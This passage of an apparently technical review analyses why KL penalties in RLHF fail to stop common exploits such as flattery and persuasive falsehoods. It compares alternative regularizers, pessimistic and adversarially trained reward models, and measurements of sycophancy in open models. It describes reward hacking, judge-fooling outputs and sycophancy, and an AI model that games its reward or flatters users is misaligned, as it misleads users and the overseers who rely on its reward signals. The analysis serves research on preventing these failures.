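χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[π/π₀] − 1

This is the average probability ratio minus 1, whereas KL is the average logarithm of the ratio. An output that has become 10,000 times as probable has a log-ratio of only 9.2, so it adds far more to χ² than to KL. If κ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

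true gain ≥ (1/κ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − κ²) · χ²))

When the correlation κ is 0.9 and χ² is 1.7, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.57 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. The formula suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ², with a coefficient that grows as the correlation weakens.

This bound has an advantage over the other ratio-based proposals. If the reward model overrates flattery, and flattery is common in the reference policy's answers, the error lowers κ and the recommended penalty rises. An error on one answer in a million barely changes κ, but a policy that exploits it heavily has a very large χ². To estimate κ, though, the developer needs an independent measure of true reward, because relying on the same raters who like flattery would make κ too high. The bound also concerns only average quality. Flattery can spread while answers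 improve in other ways, and "Correlated Proxies" doesn't define that as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues also measure the divergence over the states a policy reaches, not only over its actions in each state. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step and still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A per-step average of the KL can stay small when this happens. A tight cap on the KL of the whole episode would limit the harm, because the KL between two policies' full histories is at least as large as the KL between the states they reach.

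The table shows the median true reward over five training runs with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL over actions | χ² over states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
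| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Including states in the divergence made a large difference in glucose control and on the grid. It makes no difference in RLHF, because each episode is a single answer, so the only change left is the switch from KL to χ². That switch raised the reward by 0.13, while the standard deviation across runs was 0.27 with KL and 0.07 with χ². The χ² runs were steadier, but they don't show a clear gain in quality, and the "true" reward was again a larger reward model.

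For the two test behaviours, the χ² needed to raise a rate from p to q is at least

(q − p)² / (p(1 − p))

Raising the probability of the praise from 30% to 90% takes a χ² divergence of 1.7, while raising the probability of the lie from one in a million to 90% takes about 810,000. A χ² limit is therefore very good at keeping the lie rare, but no better than KL at limiting the praise.

### Why probability ratios can't single out a common exploit

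KL, χ² and the ratio cap all compare the trained model's probability for each output with the reference model's. The smallest divergence that can raise a behaviour's probability from p to q therefore depends only on p and q, whether the behaviour is flattery or checking the user's arithmetic.

For small changes, every smooth measure of this kind approximately equals a constant times (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), as KL does. A developer can choose a measure that makes rare behaviour much harder to amplify, but not one that makes common behaviour harder to amplify than rare behaviour.

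To compare the measures fairly, suppose the developer sets each limit just loose enough to let a behaviour rise from 30% to 90%. The table shows how far each of these limits lets rarer behaviours rise.

| Measure | Limit that allows 30% to reach 90% | Highest rate from 1% | Highest rate from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.6 | 61% | 60% |
| KL | 0.79 nats | 30% | 7.7% |
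| χ² | 1.7 | 14% | 0.13% |
| Ratio cap | 3 | 3% | 0.0003% |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any group of answers, so it hardly matters how probable those answers were to begin with. Cohen and colleagues consider it as a replacement for KL and conclude that it is much worse. They prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximize the reward become more probable, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. A total variation limit also allows actions that the reference would never take, which a finite KL does not.

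The limits lower in the table make it harder for the lie to spread. But the table is constructed so that every limit is equally bad at preventing flattery that starts at 30%, and tightening any of them also holds back good habits that start at 30%.

### Staying within the reward model's training data

A limit could instead depend on where the reward model is reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty sets the wrong limit because it keeps the policy near the reference, while the reward model may be reliable far from the reference and unreliable close to it.

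The method also trains the reward model to predict the next token in the comparison data it learns from. During reinforcement learning, a separate network estimates how much reward a partly written answer will eventually receive. If the answer contains a token that wouldn't appear at that point in the comparison data, the method sets the estimate to the lowest possible value. Other tokens receive no penalty.

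To check the idea, Dai and colleagues compared answers produced during training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The proxy and gold reward models agreed on 76% of pairs when the answers contained only familiar tokens, but on only 58%, not far above chance, when they contained unfamiliar ones. The team then trained the language model Alpaca-7B against three proxies of different sizes. With the new method, the gold reward kept rising for all three proxies, while most of the five comparison methods overoptimized. The gold reward also kept rising at KL distances where the KL penalty had already failed.

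This restrains gibberish and strange wording well, and it may restrain some rare lies. But a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words in an ordinary order, so that every token is familiar. The method doesn't restrain the praise if the comparisons came from a reference that flatters in 30% of its answers, because they then contain plenty of flattery. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reward model that has learned people's preferences well, and that they used a gold model in place of people. If the raters prefer flattery, predicting their choices more reliably won't reduce it.

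### Naming the behaviour

A developer who knows which behaviour to worry about can limit it directly. Shapira and colleagues add a rule that on prompts where the user states or implies a false belief, the trained model must not agree more often than the reference does. Among all the policies that obey the rule, they pick the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF solution. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer can reach it by running ordinary RLHF with a corrected reward:

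r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

λ(x) = max{0, β · ln(m₁/m₀)}

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference's agreeing and correcting answers, respectively.

The same correction works for the business plan if the developer can detect praise. Flattering answers score 2β higher, so m₁ is e² times m₀, and λ is 2β. The correction cancels this advantage, so praise stays at 30%. Training can still favor better criticism over worse, and a habit unrelated to praise, such as checking the user's figures, can still rise from 30% to 76%, which a larger β would prevent. The correction would also hold the lie at one in a million if someone had anticipated that lie and built a detector for it.

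The rule prevents an increase in praise but doesn't reduce the praise that was already there. A developer who has a detector can subtract more. A penalty of 4.1β would cut praise from 30% to 5%, which takes a KL of only 0.2 nats.

Setting λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and a value that fits one prompt may not fit another. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose a single λ that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts. In the earlier example, where the reward favours agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the rest, a λ of about 1.24β keeps the average at 17%. Agreement rises from 30% to 48% on the prompts where the reward favours it, and the average holds because agreement almost disappears on the others.

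The weak point is the detector, which will make mistakes because users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it emphasizes. Shapira and colleagues say that a model trained on judgements of agreement, a language model acting as judge, or a simple classifier on the policy's internal activations could serve as the detector. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

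Even a good detector leaves room for exploitation. Suppose it catches nine in ten answers that contain praise and misses the tenth where the praise is subtle. If 30% of answers contain praise at the start, the detector reports 27%. If the developer sets λ so that the reported figure doesn't rise, it stays at 27%. The undetected praise still has its full reward advantage and grows from 3% of answers to 18%, so the true figure reaches 45%. Shapira and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation and leave a test of their correction for future work.

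### Changing the reference policy

Common exploits are easier to amplify, so a developer could also make an exploit rarer before reinforcement learning begins. The developer could remove flattering answers from the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning, filter the pretraining text, or label that text by quality and then ask the model for text with the good label. KL, χ² and ratio caps all work better from a lower starting rate. With the limits in the table above, lowering the starting rate from 30% to 1% cuts the highest rate the exploit can reach from 90% to 30% under KL, 14% under χ² and 3% under the ratio cap.

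Filtering also needs a detector that can recognize flattery, so the detector's mistakes still affect the result. Suppose the same detector, which misses one flattering answer in ten, filters the demonstrations, and the fine-tuned model then flatters as often as the remaining demonstrations do. Flattery starts at 4% instead of 30%, and a reward advantage of 2β raises it to 24%. Subtracting an enormous penalty from the reward of every answer the detector catches would also give 24%, because removing answers from the reference has the same effect on the exact solution as making their reward extremely low. However, filtering uses less of the KL budget, because removing the detected flattery through the reward uses 0.31 nats, while a filtered reference starts without it.

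It is optimistic to assume that the fine-tuned model copies the frequencies in its demonstrations, because the model also learned from the pretraining text and may flatter in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Cohen and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an imitator gives some probability to things the people it imitates would never do. They propose a more cautious imitator as the reference policy.

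Their proposal builds on an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed earlier. The imitator keeps a list of programs that could explain the demonstrator's behaviour, ranked by weight, which is how probable each program is given the data. A program stays on the list if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every program ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability given by any program on the list. If three programs give an action 40%, 35% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

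If α is small enough, the program that describes the real demonstrator stays on the list with high probability. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within 1 nat of this imitator is therefore within 1 nat of the demonstrator, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee. The earlier argument used twin programs that behave like the demonstrator until something new happens and then pursue reward. These programs no longer make bad behaviour possible, because the true program gives that behaviour zero probability and the imitator uses the lowest probability that any program on the list gives.

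This prevents the lie if the trusted people would never tell it. It does not prevent the praise if they flatter in 30% of cases themselves, because a policy within 1 nat of them could still flatter in 96%. The method guards against things the trusted people might never do, so how well it works depends on how they behave.

Nobody can run this imitator as defined, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the list, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the group might miss the explanation that matters. The imitator would ask for help less often with experience, because the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, but someone has to be available to answer until requests become rare.

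### Measuring distance by meaning

KL treats every pair of different tokens as equally different. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na et al., 2026) illustrates this with models that describe a picture of a small cat. The reference model nearly always says "cat", one trained model says "kitten", and another says "table". KL does not count "kitten" as the smaller change, even though it is closer in meaning to "cat".

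Na and colleagues replace KL with a Wasserstein distance, which is based on moving probability between outcomes to turn one distribution into another. Each move counts as the amount of probability multiplied by the distance between the outcomes, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that completes the change. The developer decides how far apart the outcomes are, so moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" can add much less than moving it to "table". An exact calculation over a whole vocabulary would be too slow, so they use a smoothed version that a fast iterative algorithm can solve. They calculate it for each next token and subtract the result from the reward, as with the KL penalty. On dialogue with the language model Gemma-2B, their method won more comparisons than KL and related measures.

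A distance of this kind would fix the earlier rare-greeting example, which took 13.8 nats although no rater would mind the greeting. If the new greeting is close in meaning to the usual one, the change is small. The effect on flattery depends on how far apart an honest and a flattering answer are, and distances based on tokens may put them very close together. "Your plan is sound" and "Your plan is unsound" differ by one word. Measures of word similarity learned from text also tend to place opposites near each other, because opposites appear in similar sentences. Changing "sound" to "unsound" could then count as a smaller step than changing "plan" to "table".

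Suppose a developer found a measure that put the two answers a large distance D apart. Raising the praise from 30% to 90% would then use 0.6D of the budget, and raising the lie from one in a million to 90% would use 0.9D if the lie were equally far from the honest answer. Common behaviour would no longer be much easier to amplify than rare behaviour, but the measure would also lose most of the protection that KL gives against rare behaviour. The developer would have to make D large enough to replace that protection.

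Choosing D is also close to building a detector of false answers. D has to reflect which answers are true if it is to place a false answer far from a true one and a blunt true answer near a polite one. A symmetric distance would also penalize corrections. Raising the rate of praise from 30% to 60% and lowering it from 30% to zero would both count as 0.3D, so the penalty would hold the model to the amount of flattery it began with.

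## The view that RLHF needs no budget

The proposals in the previous section all replace one limit on training with another, but some research suggests that no limit is needed. An exploit is a response that scores above its true quality, regardless of how far it is from the reference policy. If developers can build a grader that doesn't overrate bad answers, the model can safely move any distance from the reference. But when raters themselves prefer a false answer, a grader that predicts their judgments perfectly will reward it.

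### Attackers who ignore the norm ball

Some researchers who study adversarial examples criticize the norm ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that papers on defending classifiers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Their definition of an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, doesn't mention distance.

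They then sort attackers by how much freedom each has. The most restricted attacker receives an input and may make only changes that no person could detect. A less restricted one may make any change that preserves the content. Others may choose any input that a person would not find suspicious, or any that carries a required payload, such as working malware. The least restricted can submit any input.

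One example from Gilmer and colleagues is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. The changes are obvious, but viewers don't mind them, and Gilmer and colleagues describe the viewers as colluding with the attacker. A defence that works only against invisible changes would not stop these pirates.

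*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest based on this criticism. Defenders submit a classifier that tells birds from bicycles, and attackers may submit any image that is unambiguously one or the other. The attacker wins if the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence. Rotating an image and trying many images are known to fool classifiers, and neither method has to stay inside a small norm ball.

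The pixel budget mainly served to preserve the right label. Whether an answer to a prompt is true doesn't depend on what the reference policy would have written, so a limit on distance from that policy would not serve the same purpose. This is a good reason not to look for an ε in RLHF. Gilmer and colleagues still want attackers to be restricted, but in ways that match a real threat.

Without a distance limit, something else has to determine which outputs count as errors. Human judgement does this well for images, since anyone can recognise a bird. But if every rater believes a persuasive falsehood, human judgement counts it as correct. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that people can be deceived too, for instance by camouflage and disguises. A flattered rater is also much like the pirate's viewers, who enjoy what they are getting and have no reason to report it.

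### Good policies far from the reference

Developers use RLHF because they want the model to change, and a limit on its distance from the reference model can restrict good changes more than bad ones. If the reference model corrects a popular misconception in 1% of its answers, raising that to 90% takes 3.8 nats of KL divergence, whereas raising flattery from 30% to 90% takes 0.79 nats.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried to make the limit unnecessary. They began with an ordinary reward model, trained on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained it further to minimize

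E[r(best-of-64 answer)] − E[r(reference answer)] + w · (prediction loss)

The first two terms lower the reward model's scores for the answers it currently rates highest, relative to typical answers from the reference. The prediction loss, which has weight w = 10, measures how badly the reward model predicts the human comparisons. Training therefore lowers the scores of the top-rated answers as far as the comparisons allow. Using best-of-64 as the opponent avoids training a second model.

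They then trained a policy with PPO against each reward model, with and without a KL penalty. All the models had about a billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged the resulting summaries against ones written by people. Before reinforcement learning, the supervised model won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference |
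|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic model did well at a KL of 114. If that figure is in nats, it equals the KL of a policy that always gives an answer the reference model would give less than once in 10⁴⁹ attempts. KL was therefore not a good measure of danger in this run. Adding the KL penalty when training on the pessimistic model made the result worse.

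The experiment shows that good policies exist far from the reference, but it is weaker evidence that they are better than nearby ones. The ordinary reward model with a KL penalty came within 0.6 points of the best result. Over two random seeds, the pessimistic method averaged 41.4% and the ordinary one with a penalty averaged 40.5%, although the judge preferred the pessimistic method's summaries in 57% of direct comparisons. A developer who has already tuned a KL penalty would gain only a little by switching to the pessimistic method.

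Xu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their policy does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover. Their "true reward" is whatever function generated the raters' choices, so if raters prefer flattery, a flattering policy counts as good under the theorem.

Pessimism can still help a little with flattery, as the business plan example shows. Suppose the reference praises the plan in 30% of its answers, the comparisons are between pairs of those answers, and the reward model gives one score to praise and another to criticism. If praise scores g higher, best-of-64 nearly always picks praise, so the first two terms come to 0.7g. About 42% of the pairs contain one answer of each kind. With w = 10 and the loss averaged over pairs, the best g for a rater preference of p satisfies

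1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) = p − 0.17

when the right-hand side is above one half. If raters prefer praise 60% of the time, it isn't, and the pessimistic model gives the two kinds of answer equal scores. This removes the incentive to flatter. But it also removes the incentive for any equally common useful habit that raters prefer just as often.

If raters prefer praise 75% of the time, a gap of 0.34 remains, compared with 1.1 in the ordinary model. Without a KL penalty, any positive gap makes constant praise optimal. More data also weakens the protection, because w in the theorem grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. With enough comparisons, even a slight preference for praise leaves a positive gap.

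### Training the reward model on its own mistakes

A developer could search for the answers a reward model overrates and teach it to score them lower, instead of making it cautious about every answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model to write answers that score well on the target reward model but as badly as possible on a second one. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the answer is unlike anything in the training data and probably poor.

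They attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking answer above another answer and a judge preferred the other one. With human judges, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against one with 70 billion and 79% against one with 340 billion. Two simpler attacks succeeded 13% to 24% of the time. The smallest reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

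Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data. In each pair, the loser is an attacking answer and the winner is an ordinary answer from the starting model. They then retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. In RLHF with 8-billion-parameter models, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, the highest gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality didn't collapse later. The method used about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

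The search depends on one reward model disagreeing with another. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between this disagreement and gold reward. It was −0.70 among the attacking answers but −0.05 among the starting model's ordinary answers, so disagreement is almost no guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Common exploits are also ordinary answers. If raters like flattery, for example, reward models trained on their choices will probably agree that it is good. Bukharin and colleagues list as a limitation that the search can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly.

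The repair could also slightly favour flattery, because the winner in each added pair has to score above the starting model's average on the reward model being repaired. In the business plan example, only the flattering answers score that high. The new pairs would then teach the reward model that praise is better than gibberish, which is true but doesn't reduce its preference for praise over criticism.

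More generally, when raters are biased, a more accurate reward model gives the exploit a higher reward. In the earlier example, where raters prefer flattery 60% of the time and β is 0.2, flattery rises from 30% to 76% if the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, but only to 54% if it has learned half of the score gap. An engineer who measured both reward models against the raters' choices would correctly report that the exact one is more accurate, even though it leads to more flattery.

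### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

A developer could also leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that hacked rewards are often sharp peaks, where a small change to the answer makes the score drop. If good answers stay good under small changes, a sharp peak is probably an error in the reward model. They therefore add a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, the vector that shows how the expected reward changes with each of the policy's parameters. Training then tends towards broad regions where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the expected reward.

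They compared this with a KL penalty and with no regularization, using several sizes of Qwen 2.5 model. The first column of results below gives win rates on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the outcome. The other two give accuracy on school maths problems, where the reward came either from a small language model judge or from a program that checked the final answer and its format.

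| Training | Instructions, 3B model | Maths with a model as judge, 1.5B model | Maths with a program, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

With a reliable program as grader, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points compared with no regularization, which supports the complaint that a distance limit blocks improvement. The results with a model as judge are the most useful for studying fooled raters, because the true answers are known independently of the grader. In a similar run with the 0.5B model, the unregularized policy fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. A KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the 1.5B model, and gradient regularization did better. This is evidence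 that training can resist a grader that makes mistakes, although the mistakes here were about strange formatting, not persuasive falsehoods.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour plateaus where the reward is wrong, though they did not see this happen. Flattery is a plausible example, because there are many ways to tell a user that their plan is excellent, and if raters like all of them, small changes to the policy hardly affect the score.

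In the simplest model, a single parameter sets the log-odds of flattery. If q is the share of flattering answers and g is their reward advantage, the gradient is g·q(1 − q). When the policy always flatters, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty, and training that starts with 30% flattering answers will reach that policy unless the regularization is very strong. The theory also assumes that similar answers have similar true value, so, like the Wasserstein penalty, it needs a similarity measure that puts "sound" far from "unsound".

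### Repeated rounds of human feedback

All of these methods work with a fixed set of comparisons. Developers can also collect new ones during training, and the forum version of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* drew a long exchange about whether this is enough. The article claims that exploitable helper systems will cause many alignment proposals to fail. One commenter replied that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model, because the reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy gives. If the policy finds an exploit, human raters mark down its answers, and the next version of the reward model learns from this. On this account, a weak reward model just means that developers need more human comparisons, and the commenter thought that larger models were needing fewer.

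Adam Gleave of FAR.AI agreed with much of this, including that at worst the policy would move from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He doubted that the number of comparisons would stay manageable. It could grow exponentially if raters have to correct most exploits one at a time, but it might grow only linearly if the reward model generalized well from each correction. He expected the problem to get worse once developers train models to do things not found in human demonstrations, because that takes many more training steps.

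They also disagreed about whether temporary exploits do lasting harm. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might strengthen a part of the model that later training would only make harder to detect. As a safeguard, he suggested training the policy against the current reward model, collecting human feedback on the result, then returning the policy to its earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the corrected reward model, so that it keeps nothing it learned from the faulty one. The commenter saw no strong reason to expect lasting effects and thought failures of the reward model were mostly benign.

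They agreed that errors by the human raters are a separate problem, and this matters more here than their dispute. The commenter's first message already said that RLHF requires humans to be robust against the AI, and called this a different problem. Gleave separated cases where raters reward the wrong thing from cases where the reward model mispredicts the raters. Repeated feedback corrects mispredictions, but when the raters are fooled, each new round of feedback reinforces the exploit.

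Repeatedly resetting the reference policy can undo the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues show that if developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, the exact solution after i resets is the same as that of a single run with β divided by i. If raters choose flattery 60% of the time and β is 1, one round raises the policy's rate of flattery from 30% to 39%. Five rounds with resets raise it to 76%, and ten raise it to 96%. Each of the first five rounds has a KL of only about 0.02 nats from the one before. With a fixed reference, the exact solution stays at 39% however many rounds of comparisons the developer collects.

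### KL as a device for fluency and stability

A final defence is that the KL penalty's job is to keep the text readable, so critics judge it by a standard it was never meant to meet. Ackermann and colleagues add that some developers have kept the penalty for stable training on automatically checked tasks, where many recent recipes omit it. If fluency and stability were its only purposes, it would be odd to call it a failed safety limit.

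This is only partly right as history. Xu et al., Bukharin et al. and Ackermann et al. all describe the penalty as a standard protection against reward hacking, which means many people who use it do expect it to limit exploitation.

The defence is more convincing as a description of what the penalty does best, which is to rule out gibberish. At β = 0.05, a policy that always gave the same 500 tokens of gibberish, with a KL of about 2,300 nats as in the earlier example, would lose about 115 points of reward, more than it could gain under any normal reward model. A policy that always praised the weak business plan would lose 0.06, which is less than the 0.08 score advantage praise gets when raters prefer it 52% of the time.

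If we accept the defence, nothing guards against flattery, because flattering answers are fluent and training on them can be stable. It could also encourage developers to drop the penalty once they have another way to keep the text readable. In the business plan example, the penalty limits praise to 76% of answers, and without it the optimal policy praises every time.

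## How common flattery and persuasive falsehood are in reference models

The 30% rate at which the reference policy praises a weak plan in the business-plan example is an assumption. Much of the disagreement over the KL penalty depends on this rate, because the penalty restrains a behaviour well if the reference shows it once in a million answers and poorly if it shows it in a third of them. Researchers have measured such rates mostly in open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, since few developers publish the fine-tuned checkpoints they use to start preference training.

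Some of these measurements count sycophancy in the strict sense, which is endorsing a false belief. Others count agreement on matters of opinion, or warmth towards someone asking for advice, which isn't always a fault. Rates can also differ considerably between the text a model learns from, the raw pretrained model and the fine-tuned assistant. The fine-tuned assistant is the usual reference model.

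### Pretraining text

Perez and colleagues (2022), whose *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* started much of this research, thought models would learn some agreement from web text because people on discussion sites such as Reddit often talk to others who share their views. This is a plausible explanation, but not a measurement of how common such agreement is.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, came closer to measuring the training data. In three finished models, they computed the average difference between the internal activations for answers that agreed with a user's opinion and answers that disagreed. Adding this difference to the activations made two of the models clearly more sycophantic. They then ran samples of training data through each model and scored each sample by how far its activations lay in the direction of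 that difference. Pretraining documents scored below the average training example for all three models, and almost none reached the top 2.5% of scores, compared with 3% to 6% of the fine-tuning examples.

This score doesn't measure how often a model flatters users. The highest-scoring fine-tuning data for one model consists of maths word problems, such as one about how much a Mr. Johnson will spend at the swimming pool, which have no user to flatter. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tends to mention named people and use words like "pleased" and "glad", so the score may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

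The relevant base rate is how often a model responds with praise when a user has just described a business plan. We could learn little about this rate from even an exact count of flattering replies in web text, because most documents contain nobody asking for an opinion and a language model's answer depends on the preceding text.

### Whether pretrained models are sycophantic at all

Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of an invented user who stated a view on politics, philosophy or language-processing research, then asked a question about that view with two lettered answers. Larger models more strongly preferred the answer that matched the biography. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and models without RLHF showed the same preference.

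The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, found this startling, since nothing in the prompt indicates to a text predictor that the assistant shares the user's views. When nostalgebraist reran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's pretrained models, the result was very different. On average, davinci and davinci-002 gave the matching answer a probability of about 54%, where 50% is neutral. Ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is" changed the figures to 56.7% and 52.6%, respectively. One of Perez's co-authors suggested counting how often the matching answer was the more probable one, which gave similar results. A commenter reported 56.7% for the pretrained version of GPT-4.

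When Yang and colleagues reran all three sets of questions on newer models, the pretrained versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 sided with the user in 71% to 72% of answers, and in 67% to 78% on the language-processing questions alone. Some of the difference from OpenAI's models may come from the method, because Yang's group let the models answer freely, had another model judge which side each answer took, and discarded unclear answers. The training text may also have changed. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, point out that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so even the pretrained model had learned partly from assistants.

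Studies of factual questions disagree even more. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families on multiple-choice questions. It put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before each question and measured how the probabilities of the options changed. The suggestion moved every pretrained model towards B, and the pretrained models switched away from correct answers more often than the released models trained from them. Part of this effect comes from repeating whichever option was mentioned, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's opinion.

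Gupta and colleagues tested four of the same families and found nearly the opposite. Across seven kinds of misleading cue, the pretrained Llama 3.1 switched from the correct answer to the cued one 11 times, and the released version did so about 5,950 times. For Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, the pretrained versions switched 1% to 4% as many times as the released ones. Only Qwen2.5 switched more often before assistant training than after.

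These are counts, not rates, so a pretrained model that gets fewer questions right without the cue has fewer chances to switch, but that can hardly explain a ratio of 500 to one. Yao and colleagues argue that studies disagree partly because whether a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the suggestion pushes it and how firmly it held the answer. But their pretrained models also changed their answers more often, so this doesn't explain the 11 switches. The wording of the prompts is the most likely cause, though neither experiment isolates it.

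Studies of the models' internals suggest that pretraining produces much of the mechanism behind sycophantic agreement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that contribute most to this agreement in Llama 3.1. Seven of the ten most important early heads in the released model, and nine of the ten most important late heads, were also in the top ten in the pretrained model. However, the early heads had less than half as much effect before instruction tuning.

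Pretrained models stick to their answers more often when a user objects after they have answered. In Yao's tests, the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" made the pretrained Llama and Mistral drop a correct answer at most 20% of the time, and almost never when they had held it firmly. Released models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and 6% to 52% of their firmest ones. But when the user named an alternative answer, the pretrained Llama switched to it about half the time. Similarly, Yang found that the same model gave up 59% of its correct answers when each rebuttal named a wrong answer.

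### Fine-tuned models

The fine-tuned column of the table below, from Yang and colleagues, is the most direct evidence on ordinary reference models. In the rebuttal test, an opponent contradicted the models' correct answers to maths and medical questions, sometimes with an invented citation. The opinion test used questions from Perez and colleagues. The advice test measured how often answers validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

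| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
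| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The fine-tuned models gave in to rebuttals in 51% to 61% of cases and sided with the user's opinion in 80% to 92%. They validated the user in 65% to 84% of answers to requests for advice, compared with 19% for human volunteers. The results for the pretrained models are less reliable, because only 15% to 48% of their replies in the advice test were coherent enough to score.

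By these figures, the assumed 30% looks low. But the advice and opinion tests mostly concern cases where agreement is at least defensible, and a small test in the same study suggests that the models flatter less when it isn't. Yang's group wrote 20 prompts that asked for approval of false facts, weak work and dubious plans, such as proposing marriage during a best friend's vows. Another model rated the released models' replies from 0 (complete candour) to 100 (maximal flattery). The averages were only 22 to 27, which suggests that these models usually resist obviously bad ideas. However, 20 comical prompts can't establish a base rate, and a plan with subtler flaws might get more praise.

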